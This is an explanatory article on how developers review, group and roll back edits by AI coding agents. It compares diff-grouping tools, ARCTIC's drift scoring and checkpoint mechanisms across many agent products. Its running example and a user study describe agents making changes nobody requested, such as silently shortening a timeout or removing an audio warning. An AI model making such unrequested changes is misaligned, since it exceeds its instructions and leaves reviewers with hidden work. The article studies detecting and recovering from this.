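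A grouping mistake is more dangerous when it makes a change easy to overlook. If the tool puts the timeout change in the rename group, the reviewer sees 13 hunks under a label that describes only 12 of them, and the label gives the reviewer a reason to read them less closely. If the tool puts a rename hunk in the reformatting group and the reviewer undoes that group, the program breaks, but the tests may catch the mistake.

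### Following function calls

Code review sites such as GitHub list changed files in alphabetical order, so a reviewer may see a function long before or after the code that calls it. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) rearranges the change around its call graph, a map of which functions call which. The program starts from each changed function that no other changed function calls, follows the calls through the other changed functions, and shows the result as one unit, even if the functions are in different files. If a changed `invoice` calls a changed `price`, which calls a changed `level`, the reviewer reads all three in that order. If two starting points lead to the same function, it appears in both units.

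To find out how often this would help, Gyawali and colleagues collected 9,310 pull requests from 77 popular Python projects and analysed the 7,490 that changed Python functions. In about 40% of those, at least half of the changed functions called or were called by another changed function. In the median pull request, only 30% did. One of the researchers also read 15 well-connected pull requests and judged which calls a reviewer would have to follow to understand the calling function. Of 110 such calls, 58 led to a different file.

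Seven developers then reviewed two unfamiliar pull requests, one with CG-Diff and one on GitHub, with 25 minutes for each. Their task was to understand the changes, and the researchers did not count the faults participants found. Participants used CG-Diff as a table of contents and relied less on scrolling and text search. They summarized the pull requests about equally well with both tools. CG-Diff showed one function several times, which one participant mistook for repetition in the code itself, and another participant thought some changes were missing.

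That second impression points to a real weakness in CG-Diff, which attaches a changed import or global variable to the function that refers to it most often. If the timeout is a global setting that five functions use, the reviewer sees the edit beside only one of them. CG-Diff also shows the largest units first, so a one-line timeout change in a function of its own comes near the end. Earlier studies that Gyawali and colleagues cite found that reviewers pay less attention to files further down the list.

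A call graph is poorly suited to grouping the hunks of the column rename, because all 12 depend on a shared column name and the functions that contain them may never call each other. CG-Diff could split them into several units that look independent, and a reviewer who rejected one of those units would break the rename. The same problem can occur with any dependency that runs through a database, a settings file or a message format.

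### Comparing maps of the architecture

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a map of the program's main components, the outside services it uses and the connections between them. After each agent change, it draws a new map and marks what was added, modified or removed. The developer can start with the whole system and zoom in through three more levels, down to the code. For example, someone who asked for a confirmation email can see at once whether the agent also altered the payment component.

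Twelve developers, eight of them doctoral students in computer science or physics, used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. The researchers asked them about their experience each day and interviewed them at the end. One participant asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, saw a "-1" in the summary of changes and discovered that the agent had removed an audio warning. Another asked for a portfolio web app to be split into modules and became suspicious when the map showed no new components. The program turned out to be broken.

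Ten of the twelve participants said that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, and only two said it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no comparison group and no common task, so it can't show whether an ordinary diff would have revealed the same problems. The participants' greater confidence also doesn't show that they understood their programs correctly.

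The main risk is that the map is based on a description of the architecture that the coding agent writes itself, following Rasoi's instructions. If the agent overlooks a side effect of its change, it may also leave that side effect out of the map, which could then falsely reassure the developer. The map also omits minor components to stay readable. Even an accurate map would do little to expose the new timeout, which adds no component or connection. At most, the map would mark a component as modified, and the rename has already modified that component.

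Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, use a separate model to draw and update their map, which divides a program by what it does. Unlike the Rasoi study, theirs included a comparison, with eight developers using the map and a chat window and eight using the chat alone. Both groups completed all three tasks and scored about the same on understanding the project. Those with the map knew more about how the parts were related, but reported higher mental demand. The map seems to help developers decide where to look, though those who had it still used ordinary development tools to verify changes in the code.

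### Ranking by need for attention

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that points reviewers to the parts of a change that most need review. ARCTIC works in three steps, and the researchers tested each step on a separate set of diffs (Meta's term for changes).

In the first step, a language model infers what the developer wanted from the conversation with the agent, the title of the change, and any plans or linked documents, without reading the code. On 121 AI-written changes, 88% of the purposes it inferred matched one that a researcher had written down, and it recovered about 88% of the researcher's list. Another model judged the matches, using a fairly lenient threshold.

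The second step measures drift, the distance between that purpose and the finished code. One model writes a plain list of what the code change does. Another compares this list with the inferred purpose and scores the drift from 0, for perfect alignment, to 100. It adds points for requests the agent didn't fulfil and for unrequested changes that look risky or clearly out of scope. Human annotators and the system both sorted 118 changes into five drift categories. The system matched the annotators 64% of the time, and most of its errors were off by one category. It recognised very high and very low drift well but found only 35% of the moderate cases.

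The third step, called Spotlight, proposes regions that deserve attention, has a second pass weed out weak proposals, and ranks the rest by severity. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 298 changes. In 208 of these, human reviewers had found a real problem that was detectable from the diff alone. Spotlight did much better on them than the AI reviewer Meta already had, but its own results were low:

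| Result on the 208 changes with a known problem | Earlier AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Changes flagged as needing a comment | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Changes where one of the top five findings was at a real defect | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Findings that matched a human reviewer's | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Human reviewers' findings that the system also made | 3.3% | 9.7% |

Some unmatched findings may be real problems that the human reviewers missed. But a reviewer who read only the top five regions would have missed the known defect in about nine out of ten of these changes. In 42% of the changes, Spotlight wrongly reported nothing to comment on.

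That matters because Meta requires less review when there are no warnings. If drift is low and Spotlight finds no regions, the author can declare the change correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague's review. During the rollout in spring 2026, Meta traced no defects to changes that went through this process. However, developers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The difference may come from only a few cases, since only 78 authors a week were completing the process.

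Showing authors the drift score may help them reduce drift. Maddila and colleagues compared successive versions of 193 changes that started with noticeable drift. Drift fell by 5.76 points more when authors had seen the score than when they hadn't (p = 0.026 on a one-sided test, and 0.063 on a test that makes fewer assumptions about the data). But the authors who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful anyway.

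The column rename could pass through ARCTIC without a warning. The agent did everything the developer asked, and the scoring rules put a change with only trivial deviations in the second-lowest category. The model judges whether cutting the timeout to 5 seconds is trivial, risky or even an improvement. In its first step, ARCTIC also reads the agent's messages, so if the agent mentioned that it would shorten the timeout, ARCTIC might treat that as part of what the developer wanted.

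## What a checkpoint saves

The controls described so far apply to pending edits. A developer who has already kept an edit, or who wants to start the whole rename again, can restore a checkpoint instead.

Checkpoints differ in what they capture, when the agent's software takes them and how long they last. VS Code, Cursor and Roo Code have all had a button called Restore Checkpoint, but it doesn't restore the same things in each.

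### The recovery boundary

The recovery boundary is the set of things a checkpoint can restore. Everything outside it keeps its present state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined the checkpoints of 12 agent systems and gave the term a formal definition. They treat an agent system as a set of parts, *P*, whose states change separately. The parts might be the conversation, the project's files and a running server. A checkpoint records the states of some subset *K* of the parts, and *K* is its recovery boundary. Beyond the system lies the outside world, *W*, which includes mailboxes and remote services. After a restore, the developer has:

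- the parts in *K* as they were at the checkpoint
- the other parts of *P*, usually as they are now
- *W* as it is now.

If *K* contains only the project's files, restoring the state from before the column rename brings back the old code but keeps the new database, as Undo All would. The project has never been in this combination before. Even if *K* contains every part of *P*, the restore does not change *W*.

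Wu, Li and colleagues sorted the 12 systems by what their checkpoints save. Some, such as LangGraph, a framework for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of the task but no project files, so restoring one of their checkpoints doesn't change any code. Coding agents more often save the project's files, sometimes together with the conversation. A few systems save a whole machine, including its running programs.

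### Commits, backups and the editor's undo

Unlike Git commits, most checkpoints happen automatically. The agent's software stores them apart from the project's Git history and often deletes them after a while. In its 2025 documentation, Cursor told users to rely on Git for permanent history.

A backup protects against the loss of a disk or a whole computer, so it has to be stored elsewhere. But coding agents mostly keep their checkpoints on the same machine as the project. For example, Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, stores them in the developer's home folder, according to Google's *Checkpointing*.

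The editor's undo command steps back through recent edits to an open file, while a checkpoint can return many files to an earlier state at once, including files the developer never opened. Pressing Keep changes the baseline for pending edits but doesn't change the checkpoint. The checkpoint from before the rename therefore still contains the 30-second timeout, though restoring it may also discard later work.

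### Copies made before an edit

Claude Code's checkpoints consist of copies of individual files. According to Anthropic, they work like this:

1. The developer sends a prompt, which starts a new checkpoint.
2. Before an edit tool changes a file, Claude Code saves a copy of it.
3. The tool changes the file.
4. If the developer rewinds to the checkpoint, Claude Code puts the saved contents back and deletes any files its edit tools have created since.

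Saving a checkpoint takes little time or disk space because Claude Code copies only the files its tools are about to change. The column rename needs 8 copies, however large the project is.

Claude Code keeps the file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. When it discards an older checkpoint, it deletes the copies that no remaining checkpoint needs. It still keeps the first copy of each file, which its VS Code extension uses as the baseline for the session's diffs. Claude Code stores checkpoints with the conversation, so a developer can still rewind after closing and resuming a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default deletes a session's copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. A rewind after that can fail with the message "No files were restored".

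Because of step 2, checkpoints don't cover changes made by shell commands, which is their main gap. Claude Code has no copy of the 3 test data files that the script rewrote, so it can't restore them.

The exception is a file that an edit tool has also modified, because a rewind restores the whole saved copy. Anthropic's guide to its developer kit mentions this exception, but its guide for ordinary users doesn't. A rewind probably won't undo a `sed` command that ran before the first edit, because the saved copy already contains the change. Similarly, Claude Code normally captures manual edits and edits from other sessions only if they affect the same files.

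Claude Code's checkpoints also leave out most edits by subagents, even though subagents use the same edit tools as the main agent. A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task, with its own conversation. Checkpoints do include edits by a skill (a stored set of instructions) that runs as a separate agent in the foreground, but skills that run as separate agents do so in the background by default. If the agent had given the column rename to an ordinary subagent, a rewind would restore none of the 8 source files, and the developer would have to use Git.

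Finally, a rewind in Claude Code leaves linked files unchanged and warns the developer how many it skipped. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and a hard link is a second name for the same contents on disk. Developers who keep their configuration files in one place often link them into each project, and pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, hard-links the packages it installs. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through the links, so it could change a file outside the project.

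Other editors have similar limits. Kiro, an editor from Amazon, saves a file's contents each time a built-in edit tool changes the file, but does not track changes made by shell commands or MCP tools. VS Code takes a snapshot of "affected workspace files" before each request, and Microsoft warns that restoring it doesn't reverse terminal commands. Cursor's 2025 documentation described checkpoints that tracked the agent's changes but not the developer's. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*, checkpoints still worked the same way in that version, with a new one for every prompt in which the agent changed code.

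### A log of operations

OpenDev, the open-source agent, records each file operation in a log and undoes it with the opposite operation. As Bui describes it, a record contains the type of operation, the file's path, the time, an identifier and the file's contents beforehand. The undo command takes the newest record and reverses it:

| Operation in the log | Inverse operation |
|---|---|
| Create a file | Delete it |
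| Modify a file | Put the earlier contents back |
| Delete a file | Recreate it from the saved contents |

OpenDev undoes the latest operation first and works backwards, because each record of a modification contains the whole earlier file. If the agent changed the column name in a file and then the timeout, restoring the contents from before the first edit would remove both changes.

The log is convenient for undoing the last few edits but less so for undoing a whole turn. If the agent made a separate edit for each hunk, the developer would have to undo 14 operations to reverse the column rename. OpenDev keeps only the last 50 operations in memory, so after four changes of that size, the earliest operations of the first would be lost. Bui reports that users rarely need to undo more than about a dozen operations, but a dozen would not fully reverse even one such rename.

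OpenDev also writes the records to a file in the session's folder. If the write fails, the agent continues, because the undo command mainly uses the list in memory.

The log has the same main gap as Claude Code's copies, since it includes only operations by the agent's own file tools. In Bui's example, the log omits any change that the shell command `npm install` makes to `package-lock.json`, the file that records the exact versions of installed packages. OpenDev therefore also keeps a shadow repository.

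### A shadow repository

A shadow repository is a hidden Git repository that stores checkpoints without touching the project's own Git history. Bui and Kilo Code's *Checkpoints*, the documentation of another coding agent, describe nearly the same procedure:

1. The agent's software creates a repository outside the project and makes Git use the project's folder as the working tree.
2. `git add` goes through the folder, skipping ignored files. It stores the contents of each new or changed file under a hash, a code that Git computes from those contents.
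3. `git write-tree` stores a tree, which lists the file names and the hashes of their contents. The command returns a single hash for the whole tree.
4. The software records this hash with the session.
5. To restore the checkpoint, Git finds the tree by its hash and writes the old contents back to the files.

Git stores identical contents only once. In a project of 400 files, a snapshot after the column rename adds the new contents of 11 files and updated listings of the folders that contain them. The other 389 files are already in the repository.

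The snapshot includes the 3 scripted files because Git examines the folder itself. This is the main advantage of a shadow repository over copies and logs that depend on the edit tool.

Cline, Roo Code and Gemini CLI go further and wrap the tree in a commit in the shadow repository. Gemini CLI also saves the conversation and the tool call it was about to run, so that after a restore the developer can run the call again, change it or ignore it.

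Kilo Code's checkpoints store Git trees without commits, as do those of Docker's own agent, which the company describes in *Snapshots*. Git's clean-up command can therefore delete old checkpoints, because it removes old objects that no commit or branch refers to. Kilo Code runs the command every hour to remove such objects once they are more than seven days old, and warns that this may delete a snapshot that a session still refers to. A developer who opens a conversation from two weeks ago may find all the messages but no saved files.

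#### Files that the snapshot leaves out

Most shadow repositories, including Kilo Code's, follow the project's ignore rules. Docker's agent copies the project's rules and also skips new files larger than 2 MiB. Roo Code's *Checkpoints* lists further exclusions that apply regardless of the project's rules, including `.env`, database files, logs, images and archives.

Leaving out packages and build output saves a lot of space at little risk, because the developer can generally install or build them again. Excluding the `.env` file usually saves little space, and if a shell command overwrites a password in it, neither the checkpoint nor Git, which also ignores the file, can restore the old one. Leaving it out does keep another copy of the passwords off the disk, which may be the reason. Bui writes that OpenDev's snapshots "make all filesystem changes reversible", but OpenDev also follows the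 project's ignore rules, so the claim doesn't hold for ignored files.

According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, its snapshots "capture everything, including files not tracked by Git". That clearly includes new files not yet added to Git. It may not include files that Git is set to ignore, because `git add` skips those unless forced to include them. A developer with an important ignored file, such as `.env`, shouldn't rely on Cline's checkpoints without testing them.

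Git's format also leaves out some details. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agents, notes that the system's snapshots don't record empty folders, or any file permission except the one that makes a file executable. The system separately copies the Git history of repositories in subfolders, but not that of a repository at the top of the workspace, where most projects have theirs. If the agent had committed the column rename in such a project, a rewind would return the files to "plan" but leave the commit in the history.

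Some projects contain a second Git repository in a subfolder. Roo Code temporarily renames the inner repository's `.git` folder to save that repository's files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, may store only a reference to one of the inner repository's commits. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* warns that such a checkpoint can't recover uncommitted work in the inner repository. Hermes won't restore the whole project from it, though the developer can restore individual files elsewhere in the project.

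### Snapshots of a whole machine

Copies, logs and shadow repositories save files but not the memory of running programs. Suppose the development server loaded the new 5-second timeout when it started. After the developer restores the old file, the server may keep using the new timeout until somebody restarts it.

A checkpoint can include memory if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, lets an application request a snapshot at any time. E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory, and resumes it. To restore the snapshot, the application starts a new sandbox from it, with the same programs running.

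#### CRAB and the cost of saving memory

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference restoring memory makes. They took 100 terminal tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark that each agent had already solved without interruption. They replayed the agent's actions, crashed each run once at a random point and restored it. When they restored only the conversation, 8–13% of the tasks succeeded. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28–42%. Every task succeeded with their own system, CRAB, which also restores running programs.

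These figures probably overstate the problem for someone who wants to undo an edit. A crash stops every program in the sandbox, but when a developer rewinds in an editor, the programs are usually still running, though with newer data in memory. Terminal-Bench also checks the state of the entire sandbox. Wu, Chang and colleagues note that running programs matter less in SWE-bench, where success depends mainly on the final patch. Most work in a code editor is closer to SWE-bench.

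Saving memory is also expensive. With ZFS, a file system that has built-in snapshots, saving the files took at most about 22 milliseconds. Saving the memory of 16 sandboxes at once, with 128 MB in each, took 1.3 seconds, and 64 sandboxes with 1 GB in each took 47 seconds. When 96 sandboxes shared one server, a full checkpoint after every step slowed the tasks by up to 3.78 times. (A step here is one response from the model and the tool calls that follow it.)

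CRAB reduces the cost by checking what each step changed:

1. When the agent sends its next request to the model, CRAB treats the previous step as finished.
2. A monitor in the operating system reports whether the step made a lasting change to files or running programs. It disregards temporary files that have already gone.
3. CRAB saves the files, the memory, both or neither.
4. It does this while the agent waits for the model. If the model responds first, CRAB holds the response until the checkpoint is complete.

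More than 75% of steps left nothing that needed saving, often because the agent had only read files. CRAB skipped the checkpoint for up to 87% of steps. Every task included a crash, but took at most 1.9% longer than an uninterrupted run.

CRAB monitors the operating system because a tool's effects are hard to infer from its name. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in one set of Terminal-Bench runs, and a command such as `python script.py` could rewrite the whole project or just print a number.

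#### DeltaBox

With *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) reduced the work needed for each checkpoint instead of taking fewer checkpoints. They had found that a typical step changed about 12% of a sandbox's memory and 0.005% of its file data, so copying everything was mostly wasted work.

DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers, and the agent can write only to the top one. A checkpoint freezes that layer and puts an empty one above it, and a rollback returns to an earlier stack. DeltaBox captures memory by making a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares its memory with the original until one of them changes something, so making it requires little copying.

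DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, and it did this while the agent was waiting for the model. A rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same tasks, E2B's software took 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 to restore it. DeltaBox's fastest method requires the agent's process to have no other threads or child processes. If the agent has left a development server running, DeltaBox instead restores from a saved image, which took 9.29 milliseconds in the tests.

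A developer who clicks Restore a few times a day would hardly notice the difference between 2 milliseconds and half a second. Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for searches in which an agent tries many solutions and backtracks often, and for training runs that start many sandboxes from the same state.

DeltaBox's file layers cover only the folder with the task's repository, so files elsewhere in the virtual machine keep their present contents after a restore. If the local database stored its data in a system folder, DeltaBox would not bring back the column "plan", but a snapshot of the complete virtual machine, like E2B's, would.

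None of these systems can restore a remote service. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four sandbox systems, including E2B and DeltaBox, and found that all four saved local files and processes but no remote state. Restoring even the broadest of these checkpoints would therefore not remove a notice from the team's chat.

### When agents take checkpoints, and what it costs

The timing of checkpoints determines how precisely a developer can go back. Suppose that in the column rename the agent makes 14 edits, then runs the script and the migration. Claude Code saves one checkpoint, at the prompt. Cline saves one after every tool use, which gives at least 16, including one between the last edit and the script. The developer can return to that checkpoint to recover the test data and keep the renamed source files.

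More snapshots don't always give the developer more choice about what to undo. Kilo Code takes a snapshot before and after each model call, but its Revert button goes back only to the point before a message from the developer, so it undoes all the agent's edits in response to that message at once.

The products' documentation gives the following timing and limits:

| Product | When it takes a checkpoint | How long it keeps it | On by default |
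|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt | 100 most recent, about 30 days | Yes |
| VS Code | Before each request | Not stated | Yes |
| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Automatic clean-up, period not stated | Yes |
| Cline | After each tool use, including commands | No default limit | Yes |
| Roo Code | At the start of a task, then when files change or commands run | Not stated | Yes |
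| Kilo Code | Before and after each model call | About 7 days | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | When the developer approves a tool that changes files | Not stated | No |
| Docker's agent | At the start and end of a turn, if files have changed | Periodic clean-up, period not stated | No |
| Hermes | Before file tools and certain commands, at most once per folder per turn | 20 per project, 7 days after last use | No |
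| E2B | When an application requests it | Until someone deletes it | No |

Hermes is meant to save a checkpoint only before actions that could damage the project. It saves one before its own file tools run and before any command on a list that includes `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and `git reset`. The list can't include every script an agent might write, so if a turn consists only of `python update_fixtures.py`, Hermes doesn't save a checkpoint and the old test data may be lost. In the column rename, it would save the whole project before the first edit, including the test data as it was before the script ran. The developer could recover those 3 files only because the agent happened to use a file tool first.

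Gemini CLI may have a similar gap. Google's documentation mentions checkpoints only for tools that modify files, and both of its examples are edit tools.

Frequent snapshots take time. Dong and colleagues estimate that saving a project's files with a related Git method takes between 100 milliseconds and 1 second. At that rate, Cline's 16 checkpoints would add between 1.6 and 16 seconds to the column rename, unless Cline takes them while it waits for the model. Cline's developers warn that checkpoints may use a lot of storage in very large repositories and slow the agent down, and suggest turning them off if this happens.

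Nous Research turned checkpoints off by default in the second version of Hermes's checkpoint system because most users never restored one and the storage added up. In the first version, each project had its own shadow repository and the clean-up routine did nothing, so the store could grow without limit. All projects now share one store, limited to 500 MB. Hermes leaves out any file larger than 10 MB. It also skips folders with more than 50,000 files, not counting excluded ones such as installed packages, so a developer with a very large project may turn checkpoints on and still not get any.

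Hermes also takes no checkpoints when the agent runs its commands in a container, because the files are inside the container and the shadow repository is outside it. To undo the agent's changes there, a developer needs the container's own snapshots, if it has any.

### Coverage of the column rename

Whether a checkpoint saves the local database in the example depends on the database and the tool. Most database servers store their data outside the project, so a shadow repository doesn't save it. Smaller databases such as SQLite can be a single file in the project's folder, but a project's ignore rules often exclude that file, and Roo Code always excludes it. Replit, a hosted coding service, can restore the database along with the code if the developer chooses.

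Every row of the table except the last is for a setup where the database server runs separately from the agent. In the last row, the agent, the application and the database all run in the same virtual machine. The agent in the example didn't change any ignored files, so the column for ignored files shows what would happen if it had also changed `.env`.

| Mechanism | 8 edited files | 3 scripted files | Ignored `.env` file | Local database | Chat message |
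|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies before edits, as in Claude Code | Yes | No | Only if an edit tool changed it | No | No |
| Operation log, as in OpenDev | Yes, within the last 50 operations | No | Only if a file tool changed it | No | No |
| Shadow repository, as in Cline | Yes | Yes, if a snapshot was taken before the script | Usually not | No | No |
| Snapshot of a whole virtual machine, as in E2B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

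## What happens when a checkpoint is restored

Restoring a checkpoint can change the project's files, the agent's conversation, and the editor's record of which edits are still pending. The files determine what the application does, the conversation is the agent's only record of its earlier work, and the record of pending edits determines what the Undo button would bring back. Products differ in which of these they change, and a restore that changes only some of them can confuse both the developer and the agent.

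### What each product restores

Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, last updated on 17 November 2026, describes three actions. Restore returns the files to their state at an earlier prompt and removes everything after that prompt from the conversation. Revert undoes the file changes of the latest turn without changing the conversation. Fork conversation, available in version 1.4.215 and later, opens a new chat that ends at an earlier turn and doesn't change the files.

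Other products offer similar choices under different names:

| Product | Files only | Conversation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Revert, for the latest turn | Fork conversation, in a new chat | Restore |
| Claude Code | Restore code | Restore conversation | Restore code and conversation |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VS Code | Undo, for pending edits | None in Microsoft's list of undo actions | Restore Checkpoint |
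| Cursor | Undo, for pending edits | Fork Chat, in a new chat | Restore Checkpoint |

Commands with the same name can also do different things. In Claude Code, `/rewind` opens a menu with an option to restore the files, while in Kiro's command-line version it starts a fork and leaves the files unchanged.

In some VS Code sessions, the developer can also edit an earlier request. VS Code then reverts the file changes from that request and all later ones before it sends the edited request to the model. A developer who only wants to rephrase a message could lose several turns of work, so Microsoft advises reviewing the affected changes before resending.

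The editor needs to restore the record of pending edits along with the files. Suppose the developer presses Keep on the 5-second timeout, which copies it into the baseline, and then restores the checkpoint from before the column rename. The timeout in the file returns to 30 seconds. If the editor didn't restore the baseline too, it would show the change from 5 to 30 seconds as a new pending edit, and pressing Undo would bring back the 5-second timeout.

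Undo and Restore can also give different results for the same file. In *Reverting Changes is Complelty Broken*, a Cursor user made two requests, pressed Undo and lost everything. Staff explained that if the agent created a file during the session, Undo treats the file's original state as "not existing" and deletes the file. Restoring to the start of the second request should instead bring back the file as the first request left it. The user tried the restore arrow afterwards, but the files did not come back.

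### When the conversation and the files disagree

Suppose the developer restores the 8 source files from the column rename but keeps the conversation. The conversation still records the rename, so the agent may write new code that reads `customer.tier`. Claude Code catches some of these mistakes because it rejects an edit that tries to replace a passage that no longer exists, which gives the agent a reason to read the file again. But the agent can still create a new file that uses the wrong name.

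A user of Google's App Builder wrote in *Restore Checkpoint in App Builder* that after a restore, the AI "thinks all the changes persist". Another user restored one checkpoint repeatedly before realizing what was happening. In *Feature improvements*, a Cursor user complained that the agent kept returning to an approach the user had abandoned.

Keeping the conversation can still be useful. Salesforce's Agentforce coding assistant offers the same three options as Cline, and Salesforce recommends restoring only the files when a developer wants to try another implementation without losing the context. The agent then has a record of what it tried, though the developer should tell it that the files have changed.

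If the developer restores only the conversation, the agent loses its record of edits that are still in the files. It can find the renamed column again by reading the code, but nothing in particular would prompt it to check the timeout. This option makes sense when the code is fine and only the later discussion went wrong. It may also be the only restore available in Claude Code, since Anthropic says the menu leaves out both code options if the checkpoint has no tracked file changes to revert. After a turn that only ran a script, restoring the conversation would remove the script from the agent's record without undoing the script's effects.

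Some Cursor users have unintentionally reverted the chat while keeping the agent's edits. According to *Undoing an agent's changes deletes the chat history*, one user stopped the agent, went back to an earlier message and chose "Discard Changes". The messages disappeared but the edits stayed, and the user had to search for them file by file. In *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, staff confirmed a known bug. When Cursor fails to display a diff correctly, restoring a checkpoint also breaks, and "the chat looks reverted, but the files stay modified."

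Restoring both avoids these mismatches only for files that the checkpoint covers. In the column rename, the agent would also lose its record of the script and the migration, but their effects would remain. If the developer asked for the rename again, the agent might rerun the migration, which would fail because the column "plan" no longer exists. Wu, Li and colleagues found that even a faithful restore can leave mismatched records and files. Before restoring both, a developer should copy the agent's commands from the conversation to help identify what will still need cleaning up.

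### Letting the agent rewind itself

*AgentRewind* provides some evidence on which of these combinations works best. It lets the agent decide when to go back:

1. The system saves the conversation and the workspace files each time the model is about to choose its next step.
2. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks to rewind and receives a list of checkpoints with a summary of what followed each one.
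3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong.
4. The system restores the files and the conversation, then adds the note to the conversation.

The researchers tested the system on MettleBench, 82 long engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements in a fixed order, and the agent can't see the list. When it submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it hasn't met. A run ends in failure if five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement.

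Using the model GPT-5.4 in Mini-SWE-Agent, the researchers compared the full system with versions that lacked one part:

| What the agent could do when stuck | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restore the conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Restore the files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Restore both, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restore both, with a note | 87.8% |

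Restoring only the conversation did worse than continuing without a restore, presumably because the agent had to work among edits it had forgotten. Restoring only the files solved three more tasks than continuing, which could be chance, since repeated runs of the same task often ended differently. Restoring both without a note also did worse than continuing, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes. A developer who restores both in an editor is in much the same position, unless the next prompt explains what went wrong. Claude Code makes it easy to add that explanation by putting the original prompt back in the input box for editing.

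In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomical image files and catalogue a set of images without changing six deliberately broken ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting and overwrote the broken files. An agent that could only continue from there made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning after each failure. This recovered the originals but erased its repairs to the library, and it still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, which recovered the six files and kept the repairs, and then completed the task.

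AgentRewind probably helps more on MettleBench than it would on most work, because MettleBench tasks often include steps that are hard to reverse, such as dropping a database column. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In another test, the agent got a second chance at 50 failed runs, starting from the point where each had ended. It completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

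The AgentRewind paper reports two limitations. The system restores only the workspace folder and the conversation, and it relies on outside checks to show that the agent is stuck. In an ordinary project, the tests or the developer would have to provide the feedback that the benchmark provided.

### Work done after the checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint returns the project to an earlier point in a single sequence of changes. If the agent renamed a column in turn 1, fixed an invoice bug in turn 2 and wrote tests in turn 3, restoring the checkpoint from before turn 1 undoes all three. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Replit users can roll forward again if they change their minds. In other tools, committing the current state to Git before a restore gives the same protection for files that Git tracks.

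Restoring a checkpoint can also discard the developer's own edits. According to Kiro, if a developer edits a file or runs a formatting tool on it after Kiro has saved a copy, a restore discards those changes.

Suppose that after the column rename, the developer corrects a tax rate in `billing.py`, which the agent had edited, and a spelling mistake in `help.py`, which it hadn't. A product that copies individual files would restore the old `billing.py` and lose the new tax rate, but leave `help.py` alone. A product that restores a snapshot of the whole folder would also bring back the 3 scripted files, but it would lose both corrections.

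Cursor's checkpoints don't track manual edits, but restoring one may still affect those edits if the agent changed the same file. In *First class support for temporary changes*, a user replying to Noam_Kleiner said that Cursor sometimes rolled back only some of the changes, especially after manual edits to files the agent had edited.

Several agents working in one folder can overwrite each other's changes in the same way. Cursor's Multitask feature runs agents in parallel on a shared working tree, and each chat saves its own copies of files. If one agent renames the column in `billing.py` and another then fixes a rounding error there, restoring the first agent's checkpoint also removes the rounding fix. Cursor staff called this "a known limitation of the current architecture" in *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*.

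Users in that thread asked for a way to revert one task without affecting the others, and for a preview of any conflicts before a restore. Staff said they were considering both but gave no date. They recommended committing before starting parallel tasks and giving each agent its own worktree, a separate folder with its own Git branch.

According to *Question about Fork Chat*, forking a chat in Cursor copies the conversation up to the chosen point and leaves the original chat unchanged, so the developer can try two approaches side by side. But both agents edit the same files unless each chat has its own worktree. The forked agent also has no record of any edits made after the split.

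### Undoing one change and keeping later ones

Noam_Kleiner often asked Cursor's agent for a temporary workaround to test something, and wanted to remove just that workaround later. Staff suggested checkpoints, but restoring one would also undo everything the agent did afterwards. Noam_Kleiner needed a selective undo, which removes one earlier change and keeps the later ones.

This is easy if the changes are in different places. If turn 1 shortened a timeout near the end of a file and turn 2 renamed a column near the top, a program can put back the old timeout without touching the rename. It's harder if both turns changed the same line:

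```python
send(customer, timeout=30)             # before turn 1
send(customer, timeout=5)              # after turn 1
send(customer, timeout=5, retries=3)   # after turn 2
```

To undo turn 1, a program would replace the second version with the first, but the second version is no longer in the file. Git's `revert` command compares all three versions. Undoing turn 1 and keeping turn 2 would change the second version in different ways. Because Git compares whole lines, it reports a conflict, and the developer has to choose.

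A person can see that the line should probably become `send(customer, timeout=30, retries=3)`. Even that may be wrong, since the agent might have added the retries only because 5 seconds was too short. With the old 30-second timeout, a customer could wait two minutes for four failed attempts. A program that combined the two edits automatically would not detect this problem.

Kiro avoids most such conflicts by limiting Revert to the latest turn, so there are no later agent turns to preserve. For older changes, the most dependable method is to start with no uncommitted changes and commit after every step, as the user replying to Noam_Kleiner recommended. Git can then try to revert each step separately. The developer can also ask the agent to reverse a change, but should check the result as carefully as any other edit.

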